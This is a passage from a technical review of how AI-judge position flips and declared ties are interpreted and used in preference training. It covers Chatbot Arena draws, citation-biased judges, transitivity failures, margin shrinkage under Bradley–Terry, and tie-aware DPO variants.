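A flip is probably better evidence that two answers are close in quality if many judges share it. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, and eight or more departed from the most common verdict on fewer than 2%. Shi and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as those where judges often disagree, the answers differ little in quality, and most judges show position bias. A developer with several judges could trust a shared flip more than a flip by one weak judge. However, a difficult question can confuse many judges at once. The JudgeBench pairs are hard for most judges, although none is a tie.

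If flipped pairs are closer in quality, people who are allowed to declare ties should do so more often on those pairs than on pairs with a consistent verdict. Checking this would be the most direct test, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues make the comparison. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of experts, but their agreement figure combines flips with declared ties, so we can't tell from it whether the flips matched the experts' ties.

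### Equal answers that never flip

If flips were a good test of equality, verdicts on equally good answers would also flip often. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* provides a counterexample with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that tests how judges react to citations and similar signs of evidence. In 200 of its pairs, the answers respond to a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Both answers have the same content, but one also has a citation block that repeats the evidence already in the answer, so the correct verdict is a tie.

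With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations in 85.8% of 1,200 verdicts and declared a tie in the other 14.2%. A flip requires the judge to choose each answer once, and GPT-5.5 never chose the plain answer, so there were no flips. The swap test would have recovered none of the ties that GPT-5.5 missed, and most of these equal pairs would have gone into a training set as wins for the answer with citations.

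GPT-5.5 still chose the cited answer 2.7 percentage points more often in one order than in the other, and the differences were larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. As described earlier, no such effects appeared between identical plain answers. Since the plain answer almost never won, the order must mostly have changed verdicts between a win for the cited answer and a declared tie. Zheng and colleagues also record this mixed result, a win in one order and a tie in the other, as a tie, which is correct in this case.

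### What a draw between chatbots means

Developers who record flips as ties assume that a declared tie means equal quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this for votes collected on Chatbot Arena in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used three datasets with about 160,000 votes, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each were draws.

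Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. Suppose one model has an Elo rating of 1100 and another has 1000. The higher-rated model has an expected score of 0.64, but a draw is worth only 0.5. With a typical step size of 32, it loses about 4.5 points and the other model gains the same number. If they drew only because the question was easy, their ratings move closer together even though the draw isn't evidence that they are equally strong.

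Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems by predicting each vote from the ratings based on earlier votes, then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. They summarise the gain as 1% to 3%, but averaged over the datasets, it ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

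These relative gains are small in absolute terms. For the Bradley–Terry ratings on the search dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, about one more correct prediction per 100 votes. The result suggests that draws carry little useful information about which model is stronger. They may still carry some, because the gains could also come from the rating systems giving draws too much weight.

#### Easy questions produce draws

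To find out why draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, and less likely on very subjective ones. The ratings come from a single AI model. Many easy questions are probably also objective, so the two effects may overlap.

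Tang and colleagues' explanation is that any model can answer a very easy question, and that an objective question often has only one right answer. This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two *models* are equally strong, but it supports the idea that their *answers* are equally good. If both chatbots correctly name the capital of France, the voter is right to declare a draw, even if one chatbot is better at mathematics.

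This finding is therefore less worrying for a developer who trains on answer pairs than for one who gives each model a single score and uses ties to estimate the distance between models. DPO compares two particular answers, and a tie on an easy question can be an accurate label for them.

Tang and colleagues also found that similar ratings hardly predict draws. Across all 106,000 text votes, the chance of a draw stayed almost constant until the most unequal tenth of the pairings, where it was 4% to 11% lower. A tie model in which closeness matters can still predict something similar. In the Davidson model, if equally good answers tie half the time, increasing the gap from 0 to 1 lowers the tie probability only from 50% to 47%, a relative drop of 6%. A gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points, a big difference between two chatbots. The Rao–Kupper model predicts a drop of 17% from the same starting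 point, so the nearly flat curve is harder to reconcile with that model, unless most of the pairings had gaps smaller than 1.

### Declared ties depend on the instructions

Voters in an arena decide for themselves what counts as a draw, whereas the developer of an AI judge can define it in the prompt. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes three kinds of declared tie. A tie is correct if the two answers have the same content. It is calibrated if human annotators also judge the answers nearly equal. It destroys information if people agree that one answer is better.

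Besides its pairs with equal content, TraceJudgeBench includes 100 "soft" pairs, in which both answers are correct and use the same evidence but one explains its reasoning a little more specifically. At least one of two annotators declared a tie on 96 of them. In another 100 "moderate" pairs, both answers are correct, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. For example, both answers say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the answer without citations explains how the group that settled there is connected to the Black Seminoles. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

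The judges then saw every pair in both orders under five prompts, with increasingly strict instructions to ignore how an answer presents its sources. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on the moderate pairs that were ties.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Warning about citations | Ignore citation format | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 9 | 28.5 | 89 |
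| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5 | 3 | 17 | 21 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

The last column is the least surprising because the strict prompt requires a tie if both final answers are correct, even if the reasoning differs, so GPT-5.5 was mostly following instructions. The ties under the "correctness first" prompt are more informative because the judge could use complete support as a tiebreaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tied in 28.5% of its verdicts and Gemma-3-12B in 57%.

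These judges could detect the difference, since all five preferred the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time with the plain prompt. They also preferred it at least 96.5% of the time when a first call reduced each answer to a list of facts, reasoning steps and gaps, and a second call compared only the lists. The first call may have done part of the judging by noting what was missing, so this result doesn't test the second call alone. Together, though, the two results show that many of the ties came from the instructions.

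The same prompts worked well on the soft pairs. GPT-5.5 originally chose the vaguer answer with citations in 50.5% of its verdicts. When told to ignore citation format, it declared a tie 99.5% of the time, which is close to what the annotators did. A developer who looked only at the overall tie rate couldn't distinguish this improvement from the loss of information on the moderate pairs.

#### Ties in only one order

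The results for individual pairs are even less encouraging. Under the "correctness first" prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, but annotators also called a tie on only 5 of those 42. DeepSeek V4-Flash declared 33 ties, and annotators agreed on 5. Annotators tied on 9% of the 100 pairs overall, so the chance of a human tie rose only to 12% when Claude declared a tie and 15% when DeepSeek did.

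Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared 57 ties in 200 verdicts, spread over 42 pairs, so it must have tied in both orders on 15 pairs and in only one order on 27. The worse answer hardly ever won, so in those 27 cases the model nearly always chose the better answer in the other order. Under the rule of Zheng and colleagues, all 42 pairs would be ties. Counting a win plus a tie as a win, as some other researchers do, would give the right label to most of the 27.

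Strict flips hardly occurred on these pairs, so this evidence is about declared ties and mixed results. It also comes from a narrow set of constructed examples with two annotators. But a second set of 50 financial questions showed a similar pattern, where DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the better answer in only 46% of its verdicts under the "correctness first" prompt.

#### Some judges tie on almost everything

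Different judges also use the tie option at very different rates. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight judges compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on debate topics. The judges could answer A, B or tie, and a crowdworker had already judged each pair with the same options. Depending on the aspect of quality, the crowdworkers chose A on 46% to 48% of the pairs and B on about 40%, so they called roughly one pair in seven a tie.

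The best judge, Llama-70B, gave the same label as the crowdworker on 53% of the pairs. Mistral-7B did so on only 22% with a prompt that told it to consider several sub-criteria. A judge that always guessed A or B would have matched about 43%. Mistral-7B must therefore have declared a tie on most pairs, unless its choices between A and B were much worse than guessing. They probably weren't, because the ranking based on its verdicts had a modest positive correlation of 0.21 with the human ranking.

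By contrast, the larger Mistral-22B matched the crowdworkers on 42% of the pairs with the same kind of prompt, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.08 with theirs. Ocampo and colleagues note that it chose argument B too often, whichever arguments it was comparing. Mistral-7B's many ties were uninformative about individual pairs, but they harmed the ranking less than Mistral-22B's confident choices did.

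This supports recording a tie when the only alternative is a win that depends on position. It isn't evidence that the tied arguments were equally good, since the crowdworkers saw a difference in most pairs. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed on a tie.

### Ties don't add up

Two answers can tie without being equal in quality. If ties meant equal quality, A would have to tie with C whenever A ties with B and B ties with C, but the verdicts of people and AI judges don't follow this rule. Suppose a judge makes no random errors but can't perceive a quality gap smaller than 1, and answers A, B and C have quality scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The judge ties A with B and B with C, because both gaps are 0.8, but prefers A to C, because that gap is 1.6.

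Recovered ties break transitivity in the same way, with the position pull replacing the threshold. A judge with no random error and a pull of 1 flips on A versus B and on B versus C, because the pull is larger than the quality gap in each pair, but it picks A over C in both orders. A developer who read the two recovered ties as equality would conclude that A and C are equally good, although the judge consistently prefers A.

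Random errors add further contradictions. If three answers are equally good and the judge flips on each pair half the time, independently of the other pairs, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly two of the three pairs will flip. The third pair will then have a winner even though its answers are equally good.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) studied such contradictions in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, together with ordinary cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They had GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained for judging, compare 20 models on the 80 MT-Bench questions and on four paraphrases of each. Each version of a question produced a network of 190 comparisons, in which Huang and colleagues counted the inconsistent loops of three or four models, excluding loops made entirely of ties.

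Networks with more inconsistent loops gave rankings further from the public Chatbot Arena ranking. Keeping only the most consistent networks reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for M-Prometheus-14B, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones. The gains were modest and did not appear on every type of question.

Huang and colleagues count two kinds of loops as inconsistent, but don't report how many involved ties. A cycle of three wins can't fit any ranking, but two ties and a win, as in the example with scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, fit a ranking if the judge misses small differences. A judge can therefore have many "inconsistent" loops just because it declares ties on small gaps.

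The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can accommodate two ties and a win, because in both models a tie means the gap is probably small, but not necessarily zero. Simpler uses of ties, such as sorting answers into groups of equal quality, are riskier because small gaps can add up. In a chain of ten ties with a hidden gap of 0.8 at each step, the first answer would be 8 points better than the last and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, would win about 2,999 out of 3,000 comparisons with it.

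### Closer on average, but often not close

The evidence that flips are more common on close pairs does not rule out a large number of false ties, because the share of flipped pairs that are close also depends on how common close pairs are overall.

Suppose a developer uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge 1,000 pairs, 200 with both answers from one model and 800 with answers from models of unequal strength. At the measured rates, the judge is inconsistent on 50 of the same-model pairs and about 58 of the others. If the developer treats inconsistent verdicts as ties, more than half of the resulting ties come from the pairs that were supposed to be easy, even though each of those pairs was much less likely to get an inconsistent verdict.

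If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, about 78% of the recovered ties come from same-model pairs. But two answers from the same model are not necessarily close in quality. One may contain an error in its last step, as in JudgeBench, and the judge may flip its verdict because it failed to detect the error.

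## What changes if flipped pairs are dropped, averaged or settled by a coin toss?

Dropping flipped pairs tends to make the learned quality gaps too large. If the judge has a position bias, counting flipped pairs as half a win for each response or settling them by a coin toss makes the gaps too small. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders also shrinks the gaps, but it can preserve a slight preference that recording a tie would lose. A developer can keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with all four treatments.

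Suppose a judge with a pull of 1 flips on the bread pair, where the true gap is 0.4. In a single reading, this judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when B does. The table shows what the flip adds to the log-likelihood, the margin d that best fits this pair alone, and the margin a developer would learn from many similar pairs, including those with consistent verdicts.

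| Treatment | Added to the log-likelihood | Best margin for this pair alone | Margin learned from many such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | nothing | any | 0.80 or 0.58 |
| Half a win each | ½ ln σ(d) + ½ ln σ(−d) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Coin toss | ln σ(d) or ln σ(−d) | unlimited, in a random direction | 0.32 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.58 ln σ(d) + 0.42 ln σ(−d) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Tie-aware model | ln P(tie) | 0 | 0.80 (Davidson) or 0.40 (Rao–Kupper) |

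Where a cell has two figures, the first assumes independent errors in the two orders and the second assumes the same error in both.

### Dropping the pair

A developer who drops flipped pairs fits the Bradley–Terry model only to the consistent verdicts. If the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, the model again learns double the margin, 0.8 instead of 0.4, because a response must win in both orders for its win to be counted.

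Dropping flipped pairs shrinks the dataset, in this example by 59 pairs in 100. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers that contain advertising, reports that eight real judges changed 31.4% of their verdicts on average when the answers swapped places. The most consistent judge changed 24.4%. These figures include changes between a win and a declared tie, so dropping only strict flips would remove somewhat fewer pairs.

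Dropping flipped pairs also skews the data, because judges flip more often on close pairs. The remaining data contain too many pairs with a clear difference, and no label marks two answers as about equally good. This matters little if a developer only wants to know which answer is better, but more if they want to know by how much.

### Half-wins and coin tosses

Counting a flipped pair as half a win for each side keeps it in the data. The Bradley–Terry model has no tie outcome, so the pair contributes the log-likelihood of one win for A and one for B, each at half weight, rather than the probability of anything the judge did. This term is highest when the margin between A and B is zero.

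*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) treated inconsistent verdicts as ties when grading student essays. Language models compared pairs of essays in both orders, and any pair without a consistent winner got a target of 0.5. A small neural network then learned a score for each essay from 5,000 comparisons. Compared with leaving position bias uncorrected, the tie rule improved agreement with human grades in 7 of 10 combinations of judge and dataset.

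The gains were small. The largest was for Mistral-7B, which changed its verdict on 51.4% of the pairs in one dataset. Its agreement there rose from 0.510 to 0.536, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, which changed far fewer verdicts, did slightly worse with the rule on both datasets.

A coin toss gives each flipped pair a random winner, which is then treated as an ordinary label. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this in tournaments that choose the best of several candidate solutions. On average, the coin toss gives the same likelihood as counting half a win for each response, and so the same learned margin, but with more noise.

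A coin toss wastes one of the two readings. If the verdicts agree, the developer can keep either one, and if they disagree, the coin picks one. The labels are therefore equivalent to those from a single reading in a random order. With independent errors and no pull toward either position, a developer would need 200 pairs settled this way to estimate a gap as precisely as with 100 pairs where flips count as half-wins.

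The noise from coin tosses can do more harm in training than in a tournament. If a flipped pair counts as half a win for each response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the model's margin is zero. If a coin toss picks the winner instead, a larger margin in the winner's favour always lowers the loss, so a flexible model can memorize the toss.

### How evenly settled ties shrink the margin

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated how much the margin shrinks. They assume that preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model, whose tie parameter ν they write as θ, but that annotators have to choose a winner and split ties evenly between the two answers. The probability of the label "A" is then P(A wins) + ½P(tie).

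With enough data, a Bradley–Terry model matches this probability, so the learned margin d satisfies

σ(d) = P(A wins) + ½P(tie).

Inserting the Rao–Kupper formulas and solving for d gives their theorem:

d = δ + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)exp(−δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−δ))].

The logarithm has the opposite sign to the true margin δ, so it pulls d towards zero. Its size is at most ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)).

In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 5 and a true margin of 1, A wins 35.2% of the time, B wins 6.9% and 57.9% are ties. Half of the ties go to A, which raises its share of the labels to 64.2%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels gives a margin of 0.58 instead of 1. For ν = 5, this shortfall is always less than ln 2.6, about 0.96.

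Dropping the ties from the same data would cause the opposite error.

| True margin | Learned with ties settled evenly | Learned with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 5.53 |

At ν = 5, small margins shrink by about 44%, while a margin of 4 shrinks by 23%, so the developer can't undo the shrinkage by multiplying every score by the same number. The order of the margins stays the same, so the model still scores the right answer higher in each pair.

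Liu and colleagues argue that the error, though bounded, matters in practice. They point to earlier reward models trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, where 83.6% of the pairs had an average margin between −0.6 and 2.94. At ν = 5, even a true margin of 2.94 would shrink by 29%. However, those reward models assumed Bradley–Terry, so if the theorem applies to the dataset, their margins have already shrunk and the true ones are larger.

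The theorem also covers counting a flipped verdict as half a win for each side or settling it by a coin toss. With half-wins, A's expected score is the average of σ(δ + b) and σ(δ − b), whether or not the judge's errors in the two orders are correlated. This equals P(A wins) + ½P(tie) in a Rao–Kupper model with ν = exp(|b|), so the formula applies with the position pull in place of a threshold. For the bread pair, a pull of 1 shrinks the learned margin from 0.40 to 0.32, while a pull of 0 leaves it unchanged.

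### When each pair is judged in only one order

The theorem depends on ties being split evenly, and position bias breaks that assumption when the judge reads each pair only once. Suppose an AI judge follows the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 5, but must name a winner and gives 80% of its ties to whichever answer comes first. If A's true margin over B is 1 and A comes first, A gets 81.6% of the labels and the learned margin is 1.49. If B comes first, A gets only 46.8% and the learned margin is −0.13, which wrongly ranks B slightly above A.

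If the judge gave every tie to the first answer, the learned margin would be δ + ln ν with A first and δ − ln ν with B first. A judge with no threshold and a pull of ln ν toward the first answer would produce the same margins, so forced choices can't distinguish it from a judge that can't detect small differences and settles them by position.

Putting the answers in random order restores the even split on average, although any single label may still depend on position. The labels remain biased on average if the order depends on some property of the answers. For example, if a developer always shows the new model's answer first, the pull toward the first answer favors the new model, and the formula of Liu and colleagues won't remove that advantage.

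### The correction algorithm

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets that contain no ties. At each training step, their algorithm takes the model's current margin, treats it as a shrunken margin, and solves the formula numerically for the true margin that would have produced it. It then puts this larger margin into the Bradley–Terry loss and updates the model. (They separately trained models on ties labelled by AI judges.)

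As described, the algorithm seems to apply the correction in the wrong direction. In the example with a true margin of 1, A gets 64.2% of the labels, so the loss is lowest when the margin used to compute it is 0.58. But the algorithm enlarges the model's margin before computing the loss, so the model's own margin would be only 0.33. The developer could recover the true margin of 1 either by fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and enlarging its margins once at the end, or by shrinking the model's margin before computing the loss.

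Experiments with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, still show gains over ordinary DPO. The measure was how often the model, after one epoch of training on HH-RLHF, gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| ν | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.596 |

This is a very small model, and the baseline is barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues don't suggest that the model can write useful answers. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test sample of only 240 pairs. In that case, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and part of the 7-point gain could be chance.

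They then trained Pythia-2.8B with ν = 5, because that value had scored best on the test set. Excluding ties and refusals, its answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 55.8% of comparisons with Llama3-70B as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2-72B. They don't report the number of comparisons or whether they swapped the order of the answers. Pythia-2.8B is also very small by current standards.

Repairing the shrinkage may not have caused these gains. The correction changes the size of a margin but never its sign, so with unlimited data, models trained with and without it would be equally accurate. The higher accuracy must come from how the altered loss affects training on limited data, or from chance.

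### Averaging the judge's probabilities

Half-wins use only the judge's two verdicts. If the judge also reports a probability for each answer, the developer can average those probabilities over the two orders and use the result as a soft label. For the bread pair, the probabilities for A are 80% and 35%, which average to about 58%. This label still slightly favours A even though the verdicts flip, whereas a recovered tie would treat the answers as equal.

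Averaging the log-odds would recover the true gap of 0.4, whereas the averaged probability corresponds to a margin of 0.32. The difference grows with the pull. At a pull of 3, the judge gives A about 97% in one order and 7% in the other, and the average of 52% loses most of the preference. The log-odds still average to 0.4 if the judge reports such extreme probabilities accurately.

#### Preferences hidden by discrete verdicts

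The best evidence for averaging comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi's *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They tested four judges on two benchmarks in which every pair has a known preferred answer, and counted a tie as half a point.

In one experiment, the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, so position played no part. Taking the most probable score for each answer produced ties on 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing average scores weighted by the judge's probabilities still picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

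In another experiment, the judges wrote a short explanation and then compared the two answers directly, in both orders. Wang and colleagues either took a verdict from each order and counted a flip as a tie, or averaged the probabilities across the two orders and took a single verdict from the average.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy, verdicts combined | Accuracy, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
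| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 86.1% | 86.5% |

Averaging the two orders and scoring a tie can give different results only on pairs where the orders disagree. Since a tie already earns half a point, Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 16 points on RewardBench means the averaged verdict was right on at least about two thirds of those pairs. Many of its flipped verdicts therefore hid a preference for the better answer.

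However, these benchmarks can't reward a correct tie, so methods that pick a winner have an advantage. Forcing a winner also made Llama-3.1-8B overconfident. Its mean squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.240 to 0.265 when Wang and colleagues reduced the averaged probabilities to one verdict, but was 0.222 when they kept a graded preference. This is a reason to train on the average instead of rounding it to a win, although Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect on training.

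*TrustJudge* (2025) extends the idea to judges that can declare ties. It adds the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across the two orders.

#### When averaging has little to work with

Averaging the judge's confidence across the two orders keeps more information than a recovered tie if the judge is more confident in one order than in the other and its confidence reflects quality. If the judge gives A 99% in one order and 1% in the other, the average is 50%, which is the same as counting half a win for each response.

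Written explanations make almost complete reversals more common. When GPT-4o had two options, its probabilities in the two orders differed by about 0.09 on average with or without an explanation, but the mean squared difference was 0.083 with one and 0.037 without. Nearly all of the disagreement with explanations came from almost complete reversals, which cancel out when the two orders are averaged. Without explanations, more of it came from partial shifts, so a preference remained after averaging. Leaving out the explanation isn't always an improvement, though, because the smaller judges often needed it to compare answers well.

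*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between strong and weak judges. It measured how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers contradicted one another. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than showing each pair in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging produced slightly more. That judge's preferences depended so strongly on position that most averages ended up near 50%.

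That second result depends partly on how Xu and colleagues count contradictions. They treat an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and, like Huang and colleagues, count two ties and a win as a contradiction. When they removed the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradictions fell from 21–23% of prompts to 2% or less. Averaging may therefore have revealed how poorly the judge could compare the answers without making its judgments worse.

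Keeping the full probabilities improved rankings only very slightly. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models from GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences and compared the result with the Chatbot Arena ranking. Their correlations imply that using the full probabilities put 160 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the Arena. Rounding near-even preferences to ties reduced this to 159, and rounding every preference to a win or a loss reduced it to 158.

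Soft labels can do worse than plain wins and losses if a judge's probabilities are unreliable. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model fitted to wins and losses from the judge DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat correlated with human ratings of summaries at 0.36, compared with 0.33 for one fitted to the judge's probabilities. Rounding probabilities to wins and losses generally helped most for judges whose preferences often formed cycles.

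Averaging also requires a valid answer in both orders. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both for 18 judges and found that averaging significantly lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy. This happened because Qwen3.6 gave no valid answer after the swap for 67 pairs it had judged correctly in the first order. A developer can avoid this loss by using the one valid answer, but that label will then include the judge's full position bias.

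## How do tie-aware versions of DPO learn from tied pairs?

Tie-aware versions of DPO give each tied pair a loss that is lowest when its reward margin d is zero, so training on a tie moves the margin towards zero, whereas training on a win increases it. Ordinary DPO has no loss for ties, so a developer who wants to keep a tied pair has to label one of the answers the winner.

Chen and colleagues tested two tie-aware losses on translation and summarization. Adding ties tended to lower the scores of models trained with ordinary DPO, but it did little harm with the tie-aware losses and generally kept the trained models closer to the reference model. The ties came from automatic quality scores and an earlier model's margins. None came from flipped verdicts, so the experiments don't show whether a model can learn as much from ties recovered that way.

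### Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula

DPO computes the reward margin of a pair as

d = β ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π_ref(B)).

Here π(A) is the probability that the trained copy writes answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability that the reference does. The constant β sets how far the trained copy must move from the reference to produce a given margin, and a higher β means a smaller move. This β is unrelated to the judge's bias in BayesJudge.

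This formula follows from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model only afterwards, to turn d into the probability that A wins. Chen and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula.

The replacement works because both tie models need only the difference between two scores. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a similar method, explains that DPO can't compute the score of a single answer because the score includes an unknown term that depends on the prompt. The term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out in the difference.

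The loss on a pair is again the negative logarithm of the probability of its label. With the Rao–Kupper model, Chen and colleagues call the method DPO-RK, and its two losses are

A wins: −ln σ(d − α)
Tie: −ln σ(d − α) − ln σ(−d − α) − ln(ν² − 1).

With the Davidson model, the method is DPO-D, and the losses are

A wins: ln(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))
Tie: ln(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)) + d/2 − ln(2ν).

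Here α is again the natural logarithm of the Rao–Kupper parameter ν. Chen and colleagues print the term ln(ν² − 1) with the opposite sign, but the term is constant when ν is fixed, so the difference doesn't affect training.

DPO-RK is trained with ν = 3 and DPO-D with ν = 1. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, both methods give a tie a probability of one half and a win for A a probability of one quarter. The loss is then 0.69 on a tied pair and 1.39 on a pair with a winner.

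### What each label does to the margin

The slope of the loss shows how strongly a label pushes the margin. The table gives this push for each method, with positive values raising d and negative values lowering it. To compute the update, DPO multiplies the push by β and applies it to the log-probability of A, and with the opposite sign to that of B.

| Label | Ordinary DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|
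| A wins | σ(−d) | σ(α − d) | [exp(−d) + ν exp(−d/2)] / [1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)] |
| Tie | no formula | σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) | push for a win, minus ½ |

At the values of ν that Chen and colleagues used, the pushes are as follows.

| Margin d | DPO, A wins | DPO-RK, A wins | DPO-D, A wins | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
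| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

A win always raises the margin, but by less as the margin grows. A tie pushes the margin toward zero, more strongly the further it is from zero, and has no effect at zero. This push is about three times as strong in DPO-RK as in DPO-D for small margins and twice as strong for very large ones.

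Suppose training on other pairs has raised the bread pair's margin to 2, and the next batch contains the bread pair with a tie label. DPO-RK lowers the margin with a push of 0.67 and DPO-D with a push of 0.23. In ordinary DPO, the developer has to name a winner. If the winner is A, training raises the margin further. If it is B, training lowers the margin past zero, making B the favourite.

When the margin d is zero, the trained model keeps the reference's ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If the reference is three times as likely to write A as B, so is the trained model. A tie label therefore trains the model to preserve this ratio rather than to make both answers equally likely.

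### DPO-D counts a tie as half a win for each answer

At ν = 1, the sum inside the Davidson loss is a perfect square, since 1 + exp(−d) + 2exp(−d/2) = (1 + exp(−d/2))². The losses then simplify to

A wins: −2 ln σ(d/2)
Tie: −ln σ(d/2) − ln σ(−d/2) − ln 2.

The first line is the ordinary DPO loss with half the margin, counted twice. The second is one win for A and one for B, also with half the margin. So apart from an overall factor of 2 and a constant, DPO-D at ν = 1 is ordinary DPO with β halved and each tie counted as half a win for each answer. A developer could get the same result without a new loss by halving β and entering every tied pair in both directions at half weight.

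The equivalence helps explain why ties cause problems in ordinary DPO. When Chen and colleagues gave ties to ordinary DPO, they labelled one of two nearly equal answers as the winner, which is close to choosing at random. A random label has the same average effect as two half-wins, but adds noise. Comparing ordinary DPO at some β with DPO-D at 2β is therefore close to comparing random labels with half-wins.

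DPO-D scored higher in all five such matched settings for Chinese–English, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with a total gain from training of about 5 points. It also scored higher in all three matched settings for summarization, by 1 to 9 percentage points, although in two of them it had moved further from the reference. The arbitrary winner labels seem to hurt ordinary DPO more than the lack of a tie probability does.

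### Why ties keep a model close to the reference

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a result about the ideal DPO model, which would match the true preference probabilities exactly. For a pair with a quality gap δ, this model's odds of generating A rather than B are exp(δ/β) times the reference model's odds.

In the bread pair, δ is 0.4. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of A over B should rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. If the answers are equally good, δ is 0, the factor is 1, and the ideal model keeps the reference's odds. Each tied pair therefore trains the model to leave those odds unchanged. This is a form of regularization, because it limits how far training can move the model.

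The same reasoning applies to ordinary DPO if the labelled winners of tied pairs are effectively random, because each answer is then preferred half the time. Chen and colleagues followed one Chinese–English training run to see whether this happened. With ties in the data, the margins on tied pairs hardly rose during training, and the margins on clear pairs rose much less than they did without ties. The loss fell on the clear pairs but rose on the tied ones, because the model could not learn to predict their winners.

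A tie label doesn't distinguish the reference model's good tendencies from its bad ones. If the reference model often writes a poor answer, a tie between that answer and a good one trains the new model to keep the reference model's odds between the two.

### How Chen and colleagues made their ties

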